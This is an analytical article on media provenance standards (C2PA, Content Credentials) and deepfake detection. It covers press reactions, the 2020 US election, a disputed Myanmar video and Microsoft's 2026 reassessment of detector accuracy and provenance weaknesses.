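On 22 February 2021, Microsoft and the BBC joined Adobe, Arm, Intel and the photo-verification company Truepic to found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). According to C2PA (2021), the coalition's purpose was to combine the technical specifications of Project Origin with those of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led project that gave photographers and other creators a way to claim their work. The coalition therefore aimed to cover the whole path from the camera to the viewer, including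 the stage before publication, which Origin had left to others. It released a draft standard on 1 September 2021, exactly a year after Microsoft's announcement, and the first full version in January 2022.

C2PA calls its signed manifests Content Credentials. They keep AMP's combination of hashes, signatures and certificates, but the standard doesn't require a ledger. The manifests are normally embedded in the file, so they are exposed to the stripping and re-encoding that AMP was designed to cope with. The standard also excludes some of a file's bits from the integrity check. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises this and argues that a provenance system should detect a change to any bit.

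By 2026, C2PA had far more support than Project Origin ever did. According to C2PA's announcements, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024, and TikTok joined in July 2026. In February, C2PA (2026) reported that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials, and it extended the standard to live video. It had started a programme in late 2025 to test whether products follow the standard. These figures count organisations that use the technology somewhere, but do not measure how much of what people see online carries a valid credential.

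Adoption is much narrower among news publishers. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, took over Project Origin's work of verifying publishers' identities. It lists eight verified publishers, including the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and Agence France-Presse. According to IPTC, one of them, France Télévisions, was the first news provider in the world to routinely sign its daily news programmes. The British government was still at the trial stage in October 2026, when Government Communications announced in *Content Credentials* that it was testing the credentials on some of its content.

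In September 2026, Apple introduced a different design, a camera mode for the iPhone 18 Pro in which the sensor itself signs the picture data immediately after capture (Apple, 2026). Apple argued that systems based on C2PA add their data too late, and that a viewer can't tell if someone has compromised a step in the editing chain.

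## The argument for provenance over detection, its reception and how it has held up

Burt and Horvitz introduced Video Authenticator while predicting that tools like it would eventually fail. The prediction was part of their case for the provenance technology, which runs as follows:

1. Deepfakes come from AI that can keep learning, so it is "inevitable that they will beat conventional detection technology".
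2. All AI detectors have failure rates, so some deepfakes will get past even a good one.
3. In the short run, including the 2020 election, detectors can still help "discerning users".
4. In the longer term, publishers therefore need stronger ways to certify that their media is authentic.

The first step is incomplete because a company can retrain its detector on the newest fakes, just as a forger can retrain a generator. To show that the forger must win, Burt and Horvitz needed to explain why the forger has the advantage.

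Two technical papers that Horvitz co-wrote give different reasons for favoring provenance over detection. Aythora and colleagues wrote that detection "may have only short-term efficacy" because a forger can train a generator to fool the detector. The same concern led Microsoft to restrict the release of Video Authenticator, but it applies less to a detector that forgers can't obtain or query.

England and colleagues went further and called detection "destined to fail". They expected that fakes would soon be so good that neither people nor algorithms could reliably tell them from real media, which would defeat even a secret detector. A standard result in statistics describes the limiting case. If half the images in a test are real and half are fake, the highest accuracy that any detector can reach is

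accuracy = ½ · (1 + d)

Here d is the total variation distance, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the statistical patterns of real and fake images differ. If a generator reproduced the patterns of real images perfectly, d would be 0 and the best possible detector would do no better than guessing. But England and colleagues' "soon" was a forecast, and they gave no evidence of how fast d was falling. A fake can also fool people long before d gets close to 0, since detectors use patterns that people can't see.

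### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if detection was bound to fail, provenance might not be able to replace it. A detector can examine any file, including one from an anonymous forger, but a provenance check is informative only if a publisher has signed the file. In 2020, most publishers and nearly all private individuals had signed nothing, and forgers have no reason to sign their files. Signed media can also mislead, since a genuine report with a false caption passes every check.

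Provenance is a much better answer to a narrower problem that worried Aythora and colleagues, which they called brand hijacking. Forgers were putting the logos of well-known broadcasters on invented stories, and deepfakes might let them copy presenters and studios too. If the BBC signed everything it published, and viewers knew this, a supposed BBC bulletin without a signature would be suspicious. Aythora and colleagues also considered teaching people to be more sceptical, which they thought was effective but ran counter to decades of work by publishers to build trust in their brands.

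To deal with deepfakes in general, provenance would have to become so common that people distrusted any file without it. WITNESS, a human rights group that trains people to use video, had already warned in its 2019 report *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* that provenance systems could exclude some people and help governments watch others. The report also asked what would happen if the check marks "work too well". Viewers might then dismiss phone footage of a massacre because the person filming had no signing software or was afraid to use it.

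### Press and expert reactions

Nina Schick, author of *Deep Fakes and the Infocalypse*, agreed that detection had limits. She told BBC News that generators would improve along with detectors and that Microsoft could never release one tool that would detect every kind of video manipulation. She still welcomed Microsoft's tool because she expected synthetic media to be ubiquitous in three to five years. She noted that deepfake videos were still fairly rare and that their only widespread use so far was non-consensual pornography against women. A detector for newsrooms and political campaigns would do little to prevent that use.

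Popular Science pointed out that face swaps tend to go wrong when the subject turns sideways or something passes quickly in front of the face. Neither happens often in a candidate's speech or a video call, so the videos a political forger would most want to fake might also contain the fewest signs of forgery for a detector to find.

Microsoft's publicity was less cautious than its executives' statements. TechHQ's *Microsoft unveils deepfake detection tool* (2020) reproduced a tweet from the company's policy account that began "#Deepfakes no more. Behold, the Microsoft Video Authenticator". On the same day, Burt and Horvitz told readers that deepfakes would inevitably beat such tools.

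Some reporters also confused the two technologies. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft creates a new tool to spot ‘deepfake’ videos and images* (2020) described the Azure signing tool and the reader as the two components of Video Authenticator. It quoted an analyst, Holger Mueller, who objected that the new tool required Azure, although Burt and Horvitz had mentioned Azure only in connection with certification. In a passage about Video Authenticator, The Washington Times (2020) wrote that Microsoft was testing "its new technology" with the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and The New York Times. The short news story on Gadgets 360, however, distinguished between the two technologies.

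The confusion mattered because SiliconANGLE told its readers that Video Authenticator would either warn them about a fake or "reassure them that it's authentic". A detector can't confirm that a video is authentic, because a low score means only that the software didn't find the traces it checks for.

### The sleeping-Biden clip

BBC News covered Microsoft's announcement alongside the sleeping-Biden clip and pointed out that forgers usually favoured simple editing. Video Authenticator would probably have given the clip a low score because it contained no altered face. That score would have been correct as a measure of whether AI had altered a face, but anyone who thought the tool could confirm authenticity would have taken it as evidence that Biden really had fallen asleep.

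Provenance would have done little for ordinary viewers, but it might have helped a fact-checker if the broadcasters had registered both interviews that the forger combined. A watermark that survived the editing could have led the fact-checker to the original footage, and the BBC's audio fingerprints might have matched any original sound that remained. Comparing the versions would then have exposed the added snoring.

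BBC News could already explain how the forger had made the clip, but by then it had spread widely. Neither of Microsoft's technologies would have delivered the correction to the people who had watched it.

Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI said in TechTarget's *The deepfake 2020 election threat is real, but containable* that simple edits could affect the election more than deepfakes.

### Deepfakes in the 2020 election

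Leibowicz seems to have been right. In *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, Meneses (2021) concluded that malicious political deepfakes played a minor role. Citing NPR, he wrote that the most discussed fake in the months before the vote was a video of Biden sticking his tongue out, which President Trump tweeted. The best-known political deepfakes were two advertisements from the advocacy group RepresentUs, openly intended as a warning, in which synthetic versions of Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un told Americans that they could ruin their own democracy without foreign help.

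Meneses thought another case was more relevant. A 64-page dossier about the alleged Chinese business connections of Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son, was attributed to Martin Aspen, who didn't exist. His photograph was an AI-generated face, which Video Authenticator would probably have missed if it worked like Face X-ray.

Meneses gives four reasons why there were so few malicious deepfakes:

- Social media companies had adopted stricter rules.
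- California and Texas had passed new laws. California's made it illegal to distribute materially deceptive media about a candidate within 60 days of an election, if the aim was to damage the candidate's reputation or deceive voters.
- Convincing deepfakes were difficult to make, and their makers risked getting caught.
- The public was more aware of disinformation than in 2016.

Meneses argues that years of alarming predictions helped create these conditions and so kept the predictions from coming true. This is possible, but a single election can't show it. A simpler explanation, which he also mentions, is that selective editing and plain lies worked well enough. About a year before the vote, and before Facebook and Twitter announced their new rules, the security company Nisos predicted that disinformation campaigns wouldn't use deepfakes widely. Meneses relied largely on press reports and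 finished his paper within three months of the election. He acknowledges that the platforms may have blocked some deepfakes before anyone saw them.

The election was therefore a poor test of the third step in Microsoft's argument. Detectors can't have helped discerning users much when there was so little to detect.

### A disputed video in Myanmar

A harder case, in March 2021, involved other companies' detectors. Myanmar's military government released a video in which a detained politician said he had given gold and cash to Aung San Suu Kyi, the leader the military had overthrown. His face and voice seemed distorted, and many people suspected a deepfake. According to WITNESS (2021), amateur investigators put the video through an online detector, which rated it fake with more than 90% confidence.

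WITNESS thought the video probably wasn't a deepfake. Tech Monitor reported that Deepware's software classified it as one with 98% certainty, while Sensity's system indicated that it wasn't. WITNESS consulted forensic experts, who couldn't be sure. The people who tested the video were discerning enough to question it, but they didn't know how detectors worked or when they failed, and had no expert to ask. WITNESS concluded that openly available tools without such support were "more dangerous than useful".

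The case also illustrates the liar's dividend, the advantage that deepfakes give to people who want to dismiss genuine footage as fake. A detector's false alarm can support such dismissals, while a signature can protect against them if the person who filmed the event signed the original. In Myanmar, though, a valid signature from the military would only have confirmed who released the video, which nobody doubted, and not whether the politician was speaking freely or telling the truth.

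WITNESS didn't want companies to solve the problem by keeping detectors away from the public. With the Partnership on AI, it had held focus groups of 12 to 15 journalists, activists and others from its earlier meetings on Brazil and sub-Saharan Africa. Many participants were inclined to accept controlled access through a trusted organisation, but they also wanted some open tools because such organisations might leave out the most vulnerable groups. Microsoft's arrangement with RD2020 provided controlled access and was designed around a US election.

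WITNESS also called for a standing group of experts who could examine difficult cases quickly. In 2023, it set up a version of this group, the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. Two years later, it wrote in Tech Policy Press that its partners around the world still lacked timely and reliable detection tools.

### Microsoft's 2026 reassessment

Horvitz and three other designers of AMP returned to these questions in the 2026 report by Young and colleagues. They still thought detection could never be fully reliable, and described a continual "cat-and-mouse" race between generators and detectors. But they gave detectors a more lasting role than Burt and Horvitz had, as a last resort for media that has evaded the other methods and as the main defence against people who use open-source or custom-built generators to deceive. Because such people won't label their own fakes, detection will still be needed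 after provenance becomes common.

Young and colleagues speculated, from Microsoft's analyses so far, that the company's own detectors were around 95% accurate on media that came from known generators and had not been altered to fool a detector. If that figure is right for an even mix of real and fake images, then d in the formula above must be at least 0.9. The output of those generators would still be very different from real photographs, and the failure that England and colleagues expected "soon" would not have happened in these favourable conditions. Young and colleagues add that partly AI-generated images are harder to detect, and that fake audio is also a difficult problem.

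The press oversimplified the comparison with other detectors. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* contrasted the 95% with an accuracy below 70% for freely available tools. But Young and colleagues gave the lower figure as precision, the share of flagged images that are fake. They took it from a 2025 study by Shilin Yan and others, which used leading generators and difficult test images.

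Precision and accuracy can differ greatly when fakes are rare. If 1% of images are fake, a detector that correctly classifies 95% of both fake and real images has 95% accuracy but only 16% precision. The two figures in The Decoder's comparison therefore don't measure how much better Microsoft's detectors are.

The Decoder also wrote that attacks could push the accuracy of some detectors below 30%. The figure comes from a 2024 study by Marija Ivanovska and Vitomir Štruc. It measures the share of deepfakes a detector still catches after an attack when set to raise few false alarms, rather than its overall accuracy. The result is still very poor, since the detector misses more than two-thirds of the fakes.

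Microsoft's experiments suggest that defenders, like forgers, can learn, and can regain some of the accuracy they lose to attacks. Attackers who couldn't see inside one of its detectors succeeded 41% of the time. After the researchers retrained the detector on the kind of images used in the attack, the rate fell to 2%. However, Young and colleagues expected such training to help mainly against less sophisticated attackers.

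As a detector succeeds more often, people trust it more and have less reason to check its results. Young and colleagues conclude that the fakes that the most trusted detectors miss could be the most damaging. An editor might hold back a suspicious video if the available detector was known to be poor, but publish it if a good one had passed it.

They also criticized provenance used alone. A screenshot can remove a manifest, and a forger with a stolen certificate can add a false one. In another of their examples, an attacker takes a genuine news photo and makes a trivial change with an AI tool, which correctly signs the result as modified by AI. If a website shows only a general AI label, the public may dismiss the real photo as a fake.

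The device that signs the file is another weak point. The owner of an ordinary computer can usually alter any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest, and so get a valid signature on a false statement. Young and colleagues think a conventional offline camera can't provide high-confidence provenance either, and recommend building secure hardware into cameras. This considerably qualifies the 2020 post, in which Burt and Horvitz wrote that the reader software would let people know "with a high degree of accuracy" that content was authentic.

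Their main recommendation is to combine a signed manifest with an invisible watermark that leads to a stored copy of the manifest. To test this, they listed 60 combinations of results from checking a file's manifest, watermark and fingerprint. Twenty of these justify high confidence, either because the file still has a valid manifest that matches it or because the watermark leads to a stored manifest that does. The match has to be exact in both cases, so a compressed copy wouldn't qualify unless someone had signed a manifest for it.

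The Decoder described the 60 outcomes as combinations of methods, only 20 of which reached high confidence. The outcomes aren't equally likely, so this doesn't mean the system works a third of the time. Young and colleagues expected most files to produce no provenance result until C2PA was more common.

They suggest that public checking tools show only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to forensic investigators. They also want social media companies to preserve the manifests, and checking sites to show which parts of a picture were edited, so that people can judge whether a change matters. These measures would lead to fewer misleading labels, but for now people would see no label on most of what they looked up.

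Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who wasn't involved in the study, told MIT Technology Review that the approach would make deceiving the public significantly harder if the whole industry adopted it, The Decoder reports. He added that skilled individuals and governments could still get around it. When the magazine asked Horvitz whether Microsoft would follow the recommendations on its own platforms, he made no commitment. He and two colleagues wrote in Microsoft's summary of the findings, *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, that work was already under way across the company's products, but they named no products and gave no dates.
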